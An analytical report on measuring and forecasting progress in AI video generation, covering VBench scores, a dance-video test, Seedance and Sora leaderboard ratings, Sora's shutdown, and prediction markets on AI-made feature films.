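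VBench's total score rose by about 0.12 points a month between its Sora result, dated 14 January 2025, and its Veo 3 result, dated 6 August 2025. Extrapolating that rate to a score of 100 gives a meaningless date, 2036, because the total reflects so little of what viewers notice and because 100 may not be attainable. Leading models score only in the 60s on aesthetic quality, for instance, and nobody expects the program that scores it to give a good film full marks.

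The leaderboard can also look flat because developers stop taking part. In a July 2026 copy, the best total was still 88.26, from August 2025. Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 had come out by then, but neither appeared among the high scores. Inbasekar and colleagues count 6,230 clips for a full run, which would cost about $20,000 at Veo 3.1's price of $3.20 a clip. A developer has little reason to spend that, or to let the VBench team spend it, for a gain of a point or two.

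VBench can still be useful if you ignore the total score. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record performance, treats each dimension as a separate ranking when it compares 68 models. For forecasting, the two or three dimensions on which good models still differ are more informative than the average of all 16.

VBench's team has also built a harder test, VBench 2.0, which scores creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. Veo 3 scored 66.72 on it and Sora scored 58.38, a gap more than ten times as wide as on the original. Sora ran at a low resolution (480p), which may have lowered its score. About 60% of the gap comes from controllability, where Veo 3 scored 47.0 and Sora 22.1. Sora scored slightly higher on human fidelity. Kling 1.6 scored higher than Sora on VBench 2.0 but lower on the original test.

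VBench 2.0 shows an improvement that was barely visible in VBench scores, but it starts a new series, which may not stay useful as long as the first. It uses a language model that can process video to answer yes-or-no questions about each clip, and Inbasekar and colleagues warn that such models tend to answer "yes" unless the failure is obvious. Veo 3 already scores 99.5% on keeping people's clothes consistent.

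### A dance test stuck at zero

A test can be too hard to show progress as well as too easy. For The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (January 2026), reporters from The Markup and CalMatters asked whether video models could replace dancers. They wrote prompts for nine dances, including the Macarena, the Mashed Potato, Mexican folklórico and the bird dance of the Cahuilla, a Native American people in southern California. They gave each prompt once to Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3, for a total of 36 videos.

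Reviewers marked each video as a pass or a fail on six questions, listed in The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos*. Three of the results stand out:

- **Did the person dance at all?** Yes in 35 of 36 videos. In the other, from Kling, the lower half of a body did side lunges.
- **Did the person do the dance in the prompt?** Not in any of them.
- **Were the body and its movements consistent and realistic?** Eleven videos had faults, such as clothes that changed suddenly, limbs that melted, or a head that turned separately from the body.

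The reporters found a "significant improvement" in how often faults appeared and how bad they were compared with similar tests they had run in late 2024. The faults had also become harder to spot. Nadia Arambula, who teaches folklórico in San Diego, found the footwork, posture and skirt movements wrong, but she had to stop the video to catch some of the visual errors. Emma Andre, a choreographer, called Veo's attempt at a modern dance "staggeringly lifelike", although it wasn't the movement in the prompt.

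The score for the right dance shows none of this, because it can't go below zero and gives no partial credit. Suppose a dance has ten moves and a video passes only if all ten are right. A model that gets each move right 30% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about once in 170,000 attempts. A later model that gets each move right 60% of the time would pass about once in 165. Both would most likely score zero on 36 videos, even though the later model is twice as likely to get each move right. A model that gets each move right 90% of the time would pass about one time in three. On a chart of pass rates, years of steady improvement could look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

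The zero is a fair score, because someone who needs a video of the Macarena can't use a convincing video of some other dance. But pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show how fast the models are approaching a pass. A count of correct moves, or a rating out of ten from a dancer, would do that better. The reporters' count of faults would also help, but they published no figure for 2024, so we know that faults became less common but not how quickly. The 2025 figure is rough too, because with 11 faulty videos out of 36, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 47%.

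The test may also have been a little unfair to some models. The reporters used ChatGPT to fit all the prompts to OpenAI's guide for Sora 2, and they allowed one attempt per prompt. Better prompts might have helped, though detailed instructions for the dance steps made no difference. Sora 2's filters also rejected three prompts until the reporters removed details such as a year or a singer's name. If a company changes its filters, a later score could change even if the model's ability to generate dancing hasn't.

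It's hard to say how long the score would stay at zero. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Markup that developers can improve a great deal within months once they focus on a particular problem. As with puzzles, the score could rise without warning if a developer decided to train a model on named dances. The first success might also be hard to interpret because each model made only nine videos. A model that did the right dance a quarter of the time would still score zero in about one test out of 13, and a single lucky video would raise a much weaker model from 0% to 11%.

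## Seedance 1.0 to 2.5: the developer's scores and outside votes

ByteDance released four main versions of Seedance, its video-generation model, between June 2025 and July 2026. Version 2.0 followed 1.5 Pro by about two months and scored roughly 200 points higher with Arena's voters. Version 2.5 came almost six months later and scored 7 points higher than 2.0. ByteDance had put much of its effort into longer clips, reference material and editing, which Arena's text-to-video votes hardly test. But there are also signs that picture quality improved less than before.

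### Four releases in under 14 months

| Version | Released | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 June 2025 | – | Silent clips |
| 1.5 Pro | 16 December 2025 | 188 | Sound and picture generated together |
| 2.0 | Early February 2026 | 47 to 56 | Clips of up to 15 seconds; pictures, video and sound as references; editing |
| 2.5 | 31 July 2026 | 171 to 180 | Clips of up to 30 seconds; more references; edits at exact times |

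The two dates in 2025 come from *TREND-10K* (2026), a paper on judging video quality that cites ByteDance's own pages. The date for 1.0 is the date of its technical paper. For 2.0, ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026), gives only "early February", so the table assumes a day between the 1st and the 10th. That release was for China, and Arena's voters outside China could judge the model only later. It wasn't on the leaderboard on 6 March, but it had a preliminary rating by 8 April.

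The date for 2.5 comes from ByteDance Seed's launch announcement, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). ByteDance had already shown the model on 23 June, when only some business customers could use it (Digital Applied, 2026). IT News' *ByteDance Unveils Seedance 2.5 AI Video Model with 30-Second Native Generation* gave early July as the planned public release, so the launch was probably a few weeks late. The gap between 2.0 and the June showing is about four and a half months, compared with almost six between 2.0 and the launch.

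Version 1.5 Pro generates sound and picture in one process, which helps it match speech to lip movements and a bang to a slammed door. Version 2.0 also accepts references, which are files that show it what to imitate. A user might supply a photograph of an actor, a clip of a dance and a recording of a voice, and ask for a video of the actor doing the dance while speaking in that voice. Version 2.0 can also plan several camera shots within one clip, and change part of an existing video or continue it.

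Version 2.5 builds on the same architecture. It raises the maximum length of a single generation from 15 seconds to 30, and accepts up to 30 pictures, 10 videos and 10 sound files as references, up from 9, 3 and 3. In one of ByteDance's examples, the camera follows a singer from her dressing room, down a corridor and onto the stage without a cut. Users can also specify the moment an edit takes effect. In October, ByteDance began a trial of a 4K version with some film companies, according to DoNews' *Seedance2.5*.

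ByteDance must have been working on Seedance 2.0 well before it released 1.5 Pro, so the short gap between the two releases doesn't show how long 2.0 took to build. Team Seedance describes a new, larger architecture for 2.0, and the model's technical name ends in 260128, apparently a date in January.

### How ByteDance rated 2.0

Team Seedance compared Seedance 2.0 with 1.5 and four rival models on SeedVideoBench 2.0, a test that ByteDance designed with people from the media industry. Experts from advertising and game production rated subjective qualities, such as aesthetics, without knowing which model had made a clip. Software assessed more objective ones, such as whether bodies kept their shape. Scores run from 1 to 5, where 3 means usable and 4 satisfactory. Team Seedance doesn't give the number of raters. The published percentages are consistent with 326 prompts for the picture and 224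 for the sound.

These are the average scores for clips made from a text prompt:

| Quality | Seedance 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 2.39 | 3.75 | 3.10 (Kling 3.0) |
| Picture follows the prompt | 2.59 | 3.43 | 2.81 (Sora 2 Pro) |
| Aesthetics | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.36 (Kling 3.0) |
| Sound quality | 2.88 | 3.63 | 2.76 (Sora 2 Pro) |
| Sound matches picture | 2.91 | 3.75 | 2.78 (Kling 3.0) |
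| Sound follows the prompt | 2.69 | 3.56 | 2.92 (Sora 2 Pro) |

The average gain was 0.86 points, and motion improved most. Raters found the motion usable in 47% of clips from 1.5 and 98% of clips from 2.0. They found it satisfactory in 1% of clips from 1.5 and 67% from 2.0. The average gain was smaller, about 0.6 points, when the model animated a picture, perhaps because the picture already determines much of how the clip should look.

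Seedance 2.0 improved far more on some kinds of prompt than on others. The prompt-following score rose from 2.00 to 3.57 for short on-screen text, from 1.92 to 3.31 for physical phenomena, and from 2.56 to 3.89 for natural phenomena. These categories are small. The averages are consistent with 7, 13 and 9 prompts respectively, so a single clip rated 5 instead of 1 would move the text score by more than half a point. The overall gain is therefore much more reliable than the gain in any of these categories.

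Rivals still led in places:

- **Abstract prompts:** Sora 2 Pro followed them better (4.17 to 3.86), and it also led on framing and composition (3.50 to 3.13).
- **Animals or objects that move like people:** Veo 3.1 followed these prompts slightly better (3.00 to 2.86).
- **Extending a video:** Veo 3.1 scored 2.78 out of 3 and Seedance 2.0 scored 1.93, although Veo could extend only its own clips.
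- **Keeping the first frame intact while copying a movement:** Kling 3 Omni scored 4.31 out of 5 and Seedance 2.0 scored 2.71.

Seedance 2.0 scored lower than Seedance 1.5 in a few categories. Its consumer visual effects looked slightly worse (2.79, down from 3.00), and it followed instructions for Japanese speech less well when animating a picture (3.13, down from 3.63).

Seedance 2.0's gain on SeedVideoBench deserves some suspicion because the test is ByteDance's own. ByteDance revised it for this release and added reference and editing tasks, which 2.0 was built to do. It also tuned the model's look using findings from a related study, in which evaluators tried to tell Seedance clips from real footage. Some of the gain may therefore come from tuning the model to evaluators' preferences. But that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gain, since 2.0 also came first on VGI-Bench, which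 ByteDance didn't design.

The ratings are a weaker guide to how Seedance compares with other companies' models. ByteDance's experts rated version 1.5 at least as high as Veo 3.1 on every quality except motion. But in December 2026, Arena's voters put Veo 3.1 with sound 107 points ahead of 1.5 Pro, enough to win 65% of votes. Motion may matter more to voters than the other five qualities do. The prompts also differ. Four of ByteDance's 17 sound categories cover Chinese dialects, conversation, variety shows and opera, and only one is specifically for English.

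### Gains of 66, about 200 and 7 points

In Arena's May snapshot, Seedance 1.0 Pro was rated at 1192, 1.5 Pro at 1258 and 2.0 at 1457, judging by the order of ByteDance's entries. In the December table, 1.5 Pro was rated at 1257, 2.0 at 1480 and 2.5 at 1487.

| Upgrade | Gain in May | Gain in December | Expected share of votes for the newer version | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro | 66 | – | 59% | 11 |
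| 1.5 Pro to 2.0 | 199 | 223 | 76% to 78% | 108 to 144 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | – | 7 | 51% | 1 |

If Arena's clips from 1.5 Pro had sound, that could account for the whole gain over 1.0 Pro. Sound added 84 points to Veo 3's score, more than Seedance gained, so voters may have seen little or no improvement in the picture over those six months.

Added sound can't explain the step to 2.0, because 1.5 Pro already had it. The votes and ByteDance's ratings both show a large improvement, and they come from different people using different prompts. A forecaster who extended that rate to the launch of 2.5 would have expected 2.5 to score at least 600 points above 2.0, which would mean winning at least 97% of votes against it.

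Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 are practically tied on Arena. It would take nearly 10,000 direct votes to distinguish a 7-point lead from no lead, and 2.0's own rating drifted by 23 points between May and December. Version 2.5 could be slightly better or slightly worse than 2.0 at what Arena tests.

### What a vote on one clip can miss

ByteDance Seed wrote that users had moved from wanting a clip to wanting a finished "creative work", and most of what the company announced for 2.5 serves that demand. Some of it also addresses weaknesses that showed up in ByteDance's own tests of 2.0. Among the tasks that used reference material, 2.0 did worst at extending a video. Version 2.5 can extend a clip repeatedly to make a video several minutes long.

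Most of this can't affect Arena's text-to-video votes, because voters compare single clips made only from a text prompt. A higher limit on clip length helps only if Arena requests longer clips and the prompt has enough story to fill them.

A large improvement on a few prompts can barely change such an average. Suppose 2.5 has a 200-point advantage over 2.0 on the one prompt in 25 that calls for a long story with several scenes, and is level with it on the rest. It would win 76% of votes on the long stories and 50% on the others, or about 51% overall, which is a 7-point lead. A 7-point advantage on every prompt would produce the same rating.

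If this is what happened, outside tests with reference material should favour 2.5. *ProxyGenBench* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests one of the abilities that ByteDance said it had strengthened, following a rough 3D animation. In one scene, simple shapes stand for a violinist and a baker at a table. The model has to keep their positions and movements, turn the shapes into believable people, and give each the right clothes and voice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the result against a checklist, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 93% of its marks.

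Version 2.5 averaged 0.692 out of 1, compared with 0.636 for 2.0, on the 190 cases without separate sound files that every model completed. Tang and colleagues also computed a stricter score, which multiplies a clip's average by the square of the share of 12 layout and movement checks it passes. A clip that averages 0.8 but passes only 9 of the 12 gets 0.8 × 0.75², or 0.45. Version 2.5 led by 0.069 on this score, but the lead fell just short of statistical significance after they adjusted for the number of models compared. Version 2.0 passed all 12 checks slightly more often, in 17% of clips compared with 14% for 2.5.

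The gain is therefore real but small, similar to 2.5's lead of less than two points on OmniVBench, which also tests references. Both results are consistent with 2.5 having improved on things Arena doesn't test, though neither gain is as large as the one from 1.5 Pro to 2.0.

Results for clips with several shots are less favourable. *Beyond Coherence* (Zeng, Liao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 295 prompts for 15-second videos, specifying each shot and how one should lead into the next. A prompt might ask for a dissolve, or for the sound of the next scene to begin before its picture appears. Version 2.5 scored 0.631 overall and 2.0 scored 0.629. Version 2.5 was better at giving each shot the right length (0.848 against 0.739) and at matching sound to picture, but 2.0 was better at showing the events in the prompt (0.800 against 0.766) and at all three kinds of transition.

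Fifteen seconds is also the longest clip that 2.0 can make in one go, so 2.5's ability to make longer clips gave it no advantage in this test. Employees of rival companies took part in both studies (Tencent's in the first, Alibaba's in the second), but they had no obvious reason to favour one version of Seedance over the other.

### Or did the picture stop improving as fast?

The near-tie may simply mean that 2.5's clips don't look much better than 2.0's. Besides longer videos, ByteDance promised "notable gains in image, audio, and motion quality", with more natural skin, eyes and lighting. Arena's voters can see and hear all of these in a short clip, yet they split their votes almost evenly.

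Voters could still tell good models apart. In December, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was 54 points ahead of Seedance 2.5, and Kling 4.0 was 18 points ahead. Both came out after Seedance 2.5, so they don't show what was possible in July. But Google's first Gemini Omni Flash, which came out two months before Seedance 2.5, was also 24 points ahead. If Seedance's picture quality was improving more slowly, the cause was more likely something at ByteDance than a limit on the whole field.

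Zeng and colleagues' image-quality scores don't show whether Seedance 2.5 improved on 2.0. Version 2.5 scored 0.544 and 2.0 scored 0.539, but Ovi, an open model that ranked third from last overall, scored 0.541, so the measure would probably miss a real improvement. On physical plausibility, 2.5 led by 0.845 to 0.829.

A hands-on comparison suggests that 2.5's strengths are visual. For DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (November 2026), a reporter tried 2.5 against Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0. Seedance did best on a nine-step dance, an actor's changing emotions and the light of a flame moving across a face. It did less well with reference pictures, where it lost a scooter and turned a U-shaped magnet into a round one, and it couldn't twirl spaghetti convincingly. These are single scenes, and the reporter didn't try 2.0, so the comparison can't show what improved between versions.

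Seedance 2.5 probably follows references somewhat better than 2.0 and looks only slightly better on an ordinary prompt. It is unclear why visual quality improved so little. ByteDance may have focused on video length and control instead, in which case the next version could bring another large gain in votes. Or it may have tried to improve visual quality and found that the easy improvements had already been made.

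Several tests could help to separate these explanations:

- **Votes by type of prompt.** Arena could compare the two versions separately on long stories, fast action and simple scenes. A lead confined to long stories would mean that the overall rating hides progress. A tie everywhere would favour a slowdown.
- **Thirty-second stories.** Viewers could compare one 30-second clip from 2.5 with a 15-second clip from 2.0 that 2.0 then extends to 30. If 2.5 won by 50 points, about 190 votes would be enough to detect it.
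- **The same references and edits.** Both versions could get identical files, within 2.0's limit of nine pictures, and make the same changes to the same footage. Arena already has a separate video-editing leaderboard that could supply some of these votes.
- **ByteDance's old test.** The same kind of experts could rate 2.5 on the 326 prompts used for 2.0, without knowing which version made each clip. Motion scored 3.75 in 2.0, which left room to improve. A score near 3.8 for 2.5 would point to a slowdown, while one above 4 would suggest that Arena's prompts are too easy to show the gain.

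Even if these tests showed a clear slowdown, outsiders couldn't tell whether ByteDance had reached a technical limit or had worked on other things. They would need to know how much computing power and staff time went into each part of 2.5.

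## Sora to Sora 2: a large step, then a closure

OpenAI's Sora 2 scored about 270 points higher than the original Sora on Arena's voter-based leaderboard, one of the largest gains there between two versions of a model. Less than six months after releasing it, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two versions would have predicted a better third, but by December 2026 OpenAI hadn't released one.

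### Nine months or nineteen

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 but didn't release it to the public. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced its release to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, though not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) followed on 30 September 2025, and invited users in the United States and Canada began getting access to the new model that day.

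Sora 2 was released 295 days, or nearly ten months, after Sora, but the announcements were 19 to 20 months apart. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils Sora 2 along with a new iOS app* counted from the release, saying Sora 2 came "just 10 months" after the original. Counting from announcement to announcement makes OpenAI look about half as fast.

The release interval fits the voting data better. In December 2024 OpenAI released Sora Turbo, which it described as much faster than the model it had shown in February. The public never got the February model, so Arena's rating for "Sora" is presumably a rating of Turbo. The longer interval, counted from February, better shows how long OpenAI needed to get from one working model to the next. For developers there is no interval to measure, because OpenAI's video API (the service that lets other companies' software use the model) launched with Sora 2 already in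 it, on 6 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

### How much of the step was sound

Judging by the order of OpenAI's entries, Arena rated Sora at 1071 ± 14, Sora 2 at 1342 ± 8 and Sora 2 Pro, a higher-quality variant, at 1367 ± 9 on 6 March 2026.

| Compared with Sora | Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Lead without the estimated effect of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 271 | 83% | 171 to 187 |
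| Sora 2 Pro | 296 | 85% | 196 to 212 |

Sora made silent clips, and Sora 2 adds speech and sound effects. Nobody has published ratings of Sora 2 with its sound switched off, so the last column subtracts the 84 to 100 points that sound added to the ratings of Google's Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast. Because that figure comes from another company's models, it could be wrong for Sora 2 by tens of points. Even so, most of the gain seems to have come from the picture, since by this estimate Sora 2 without sound would still win about three in four votes against Sora.

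The rate of improvement again depends on which dates are used. With 84 points subtracted for sound, OpenAI gained about 10 points a month between announcements and 19 between releases. Google's step from Veo 2 to Veo 3, also adjusted for sound, was about 18 points a month between announcements and 26 between releases. Google was faster on both measures, although its release dates are for developers and OpenAI's are for consumers. Comparing OpenAI's releases with Google's announcements would wrongly put OpenAI slightly ahead.

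Much of the improvement from Sora to Sora 2 was OpenAI catching up with competitors. By the time OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, many competitors already offered video models, and the reception was mixed, VentureBeat recalled. In August 2025 The Information reported that Sora ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from Google and several Chinese companies. Sora 2 then brought OpenAI level with the leaders. In the March snapshot, its rating was one point above that of Veo 3 with sound, which Google had announced four months before Sora 2.

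Arena's March rating for Sora 2 may also combine votes on two slightly different models. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI switched the name "sora-2" in its API to a version dated 8 December 2025, and Arena may have used that name.

### "The GPT-3.5 moment for video"

OpenAI called the first Sora "the GPT-1 moment for video" and Sora 2 "what we think may be the GPT-3.5 moment for video". GPT-1 was a research language model from 2018 that few people outside the field used. GPT-3.5 was the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT, in late 2022. Taken literally, the comparison means that OpenAI made as much progress in about 19 months with video as it had in more than four years with text. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, made the same comparison in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*.

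The announcement supports the comparison with sample clips and descriptions. A skater lands a triple axel with a cat on her head, and someone does a backflip on a paddleboard that rocks as a real one would. OpenAI also wrote that when a basketball player misses a shot, earlier models might teleport the ball to the hoop, while in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. The announcement includes no success rates and no clips from the old Sora for the same prompts.

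Chosen clips show that a model can do something at least once. If Sora 2 managed the skater and the cat on only one attempt in 20, a team that made 50 clips would still have a 92% chance of at least one success. The basketball claim would be easy to test by asking each version for 100 missed shots and counting the rebounds. The baseline was certainly low, since OpenAI had admitted in 2024 that Sora "often generates unrealistic physics". Sora 2 beat Veo 3 on MMGR's physical interactions, but that result doesn't compare it with the first Sora.

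The evidence supports a large improvement, and Arena's votes support this more strongly than OpenAI's page does. The evidence doesn't support the comparison with GPT-3.5, because nobody can say how many Elo points separate a GPT-1 moment from a GPT-3.5 moment, or how many months should pass before the next one.

If "GPT-3.5 moment" meant the point when the public adopts a technology and keeps using it, the comparison was poor. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* cites an estimate from the analytics firm Appfigures of 100,000 downloads on the first day, when the app was invitation-only. Downloads later passed a million, reportedly sooner than ChatGPT's had. But by January 2026 the app had dropped out of the top 100 on Apple's US store.

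### From new features to closure in five days

OpenAI was still adding features to Sora up to the week of the announcement. TechInformed reports that OpenAI expanded the API on 12 March 2026 with longer clips, video extension and 1080p output for Sora 2 Pro, withdrew the first Sora for users in the United States the next day, and added an editor on 19 March. The withdrawal looked like the routine retirement of an old model, because OpenAI told users in its notice, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, that Sora 2 would be the only video tool "available going forward".

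On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would shut down both the app and the API. It closed the website and the app on 26 April, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and scheduled the API shutdown for 24 September. OpenAI's *Deprecations* normally names a replacement for each retired model, but it lists none for Sora 2.

Explaining the closure publicly, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the Sora team would continue to work on "world simulation research to advance robotics" (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). This research develops models that predict how physical scenes unfold, which a robot could use to plan. If the team did continue, OpenAI's video research may have kept improving after the closure, but outsiders would have had no product to test.

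News reports put more weight on cost. Axios noted that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora lost about $1 million a day while its users fell from about a million to under half that. It also reports that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable work. If the daily loss and the lower user count describe the same period, OpenAI was losing more than $2 a day on each remaining user.

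The cost of running Sora is uncertain. A November commentary in DoNews cites estimates of around $10 million a day for running it and over $10 million a month for computing. These figures are hard to reconcile, since computing should be most of the cost of running a video model. The accounts give the same motive for the closure. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes it as part of OpenAI's cuts to "side projects" that needed many servers, while Google and xAI continued theirs.

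None of this shows that Sora had stopped getting better. OpenAI had improved the API 12 days before announcing its end. The useful warning signs were commercial. Sora was falling in the app store rankings and was expensive to run, and OpenAI had more profitable uses for its chips. A forecaster who looked only at release dates and ratings would have missed these signs.

### Reports of a restart

Sora may come back through another company. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the Hollywood producer was founding a start-up with Peebles to train video models for filmmakers. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to let the start-up adapt Sora and sell it as a professional film tool.

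智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) summarises the October report, which said OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up. The two sides had not agreed whether the start-up would get Sora's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and neither had commented publicly. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the talks could still fail.

In mid-November OpenAI still described Sora as no longer available. Its closest new product was an image model that can make GIFs, not a successor to Sora 2. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) presents the GIF feature as a way to animate a mascot or a product shot.

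If Sora were restarted, forecasters might disagree about whether the result was "the next Sora". The start-up might sell Sora 2 with better controls, retrain it heavily, or put the name on its own model. Only heavy retraining would clearly continue the series, and even then a different team with different funding would have done it. A forecast about a named product therefore needs to define in advance what counts as its next version.

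### One product or the best available

On 1 December 2026, 14 months after the release of Sora 2, OpenAI's best model was still Sora 2 Pro. Arena rated it at 1368, one point higher than in March. It had fallen from fourth place to 14th, and every model above it came from another developer. A forecast made at the start of 2026 by extending Sora's gain in picture quality, 10 to 19 points a month, would have put OpenAI's newest model at about 1480 to 1610 by that date.

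The best model from any company scored 1541, inside the predicted range. This was partly luck, because the range is 130 points wide and there was no strong reason to expect the whole field to improve at Sora's pace. A forecast that extended the field's flat trend over the winter would have been about 160 points too low. Forecasting the best available model protects against one company's exit, but the size of the next gain is still hard to predict.

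The protection is considerable, though. If Google had withdrawn all its models in December, the best remaining one would have been Kling 4.0 at 1505, only 36 points below Google's best. In March it would have been Sora 2 Pro, 14 points below. A forecast covering only Google's models would have had no models left to apply to.

If each of the nine companies ahead of OpenAI in December had a one-in-three chance of leaving the market within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would leave would be (1/3)^9, or about one in 20,000. The real figure must be higher because the companies share some risks, such as a chip shortage, a court ruling on training data or a loss of investor interest.

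Cost is one of those shared risks. According to the commentary in DoNews, the day after the Sora announcement ByteDance's video app Jimeng raised the price of a 15-second clip from 45 credits to 120. By March 2026, Kuaishou's Kling had annualized revenue of nearly $500 million, about five times the figure a year earlier, and it later raised almost $3 billion. But it had lost more than 2 billion yuan since the start of 2025 and didn't expect a profitable quarter until the end of 2028, so its future versions depend on investors continuing to fund it as well as on research.

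Other companies' new models have raised the top rating by 160 points since March without OpenAI. The closure may still have affected the field's progress. If OpenAI had continued, it might have led the leaderboard by December or pushed its rivals to release sooner.

For a single product, it makes sense to forecast the chance that the developer releases another version by a given date separately from the gain if it does. With a 70% chance of release and a likely gain of 150 points, the expected gain is 105 points, but the actual outcome will probably be either no gain or a gain near 150.

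Closing a model also makes it harder to compare with newer ones. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Kling 4.0 joined Arena's leaderboard after the date OpenAI had set for closing the API. Unless Arena had stored clips from Sora 2 Pro, voters couldn't compare it directly with either model, and the 173-point gap between Sora 2 Pro and the leader depends on how each did against other models. Researchers who write a new test can't run it on Sora 2 without access to the model.

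## Forecasting a full film from a prompt

Since 2023, people have been betting on whether an AI system will be able to make a good feature film from a single prompt by early 2028. The latest dated price, from June 2026, implied a 32% chance. Extrapolating the trend in clip length gives much later dates, or no date at all, depending on where the trend starts. But an AI system can also assemble a film from hundreds of short clips, in which case the difficulty is keeping the clips consistent and editing them into a story.

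### What the market asks

In Manifold's *will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a prompt for a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The result should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". The generated film doesn't have to pass a full Turing test (here, convincing viewers that people made it) "as long as it's pretty good". The system can be private if someone confirms that it exists.

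Manifold is a prediction market where people use play money called mana (Ṁ) to buy shares in YES or NO, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. By June 2026, 4,463 people had traded about Ṁ12 million on this question, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. A single trade can still move the price. In May 2025, someone lowered it from 37% to 35% by spending Ṁ1,000 on NO, the amount Manifold offers new users to get started.

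| Date | Price | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 30%, then about 40% | OpenAI shows Sora |
| Early 2025 | 37% to 40% | – |
| 24 May 2025 | 38% | Google announced Veo 3 four days earlier |
| 18 April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March |
| 10 June 2026 | 32% | Google announced Gemini Omni Flash in May |

The figures for February 2024 come from Alexander's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). The first Sora moved the price by about ten points, and Veo 3 hardly moved it. One Manifold trader took this as a sign that the market was well calibrated, since the price already reflected progress of that kind. Another replied that the evidence was too weak. That is correct, because inattentive traders would also have left the price alone.

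Much of the fall from 38% to 26% may only reflect there being less time left. If the chance of success were equal in every remaining month, a price of 38% with 31 months to go would fall to 27% with 20 months to go, without any new information. That assumption is rather crude, because a trader who expects success just before the deadline has no reason to lower their estimate early. At least one trader also sold because of the news about Sora. The same calculation gives 25% for June 2026, so the actual price of 32% suggests that traders had become a little more optimistic, or that a few large trades had pushed it up.

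Alexander himself started much lower, giving a 2% chance in *grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023) that by 1 January 2028 AI could make a film to order "equal in quality to existing big-budget movies". One trader argued that the market should therefore be no higher than 2% or 3%. But the market's wording is looser, since "pretty good" is enough. Alexander will judge the outcome, so traders are partly betting on how he'll interpret his own question.

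Traders also disagree about what counts as a prompt. One thought that supplying a full script would break the rules. Another suggested that a system should qualify if one person could use it to make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or 1,000 films with 20,000 seconds. Under that test, the system could combine any number of models, as long as nobody steps in to fix a particular film.

### Other forecasts

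FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, considered almost the same question in mid-2026 and called success "very unlikely". Its version set a deadline of 1 January 2028 and added a minimum length of 90 minutes. It noted that leading models still made clips lasting seconds, and that feature-length AI films such as *Hell Grind* (95 minutes) had needed thousands of manual generations and heavy editing. It also expected companies to invest in tools for filmmakers, who want to stay in control, rather than in systems that replace them. It thought its forecast could be proved wrong if a large laboratory privately demonstrated a system that plans a film and assembles it from clips.

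"Very unlikely" could mean 2% or 15%, so nobody will be able to score this forecast properly. It still sounds well below the market's 32%, and the stricter length requirement can't explain much of the difference because Alexander's own example is 120 minutes long.

Lowering the standard raises the estimate a lot. Manifold's *will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* requires a film on the level of *The Room*, a famously bad film from 2003. The plot must be minimally coherent, and the whole film mustn't be too painful to watch. Traders put the probability at 68% in September 2024, though there were only 205 of them. In February 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, expected AI feature films by 2030. Their question seems to have required only that AI make the pictures and sound, leaving people free to write the script and edit.

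Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* has the clearest rules about human help. The prompt can be up to 2,048 characters long, and a film doesn't count if a person joined the scenes or picked the best ones.

Along with his 2% forecast for films, Alexander gave a 40% chance that AI could make a short cartoon clip that "kind of resembles what you want" by 2028. Video models could do much better than that by 2025. If anything, he was too cautious about clips, but this is weak evidence about whether 2% was too low for films.

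### The traders' arguments

After Veo 3 came out, one trader was impressed but still saw a long way to go, because its eight-second clips were recognisably AI, had small faults in emotion and consistency, and would have to become "1000x the length" (900 times, for a 120-minute film). The trader thought the most likely way to a YES was a language model using a 30-second video model as a tool, prompting it many times in detail. Models that can generate 30-second clips arrived in 2026.

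A model can be excellent at eight-second clips without being able to produce the cuts, scenes, plot and characters with goals that a 90-minute film needs. The usual counterargument is that extra length gets easier, because a model that can make one second of video has already learned a great deal of physics, and going from one hour to two requires hardly anything new. This is plausible for the last step. One trader asked what skill a 120-minute film takes that a 90-minute film doesn't, and it's hard to name one.

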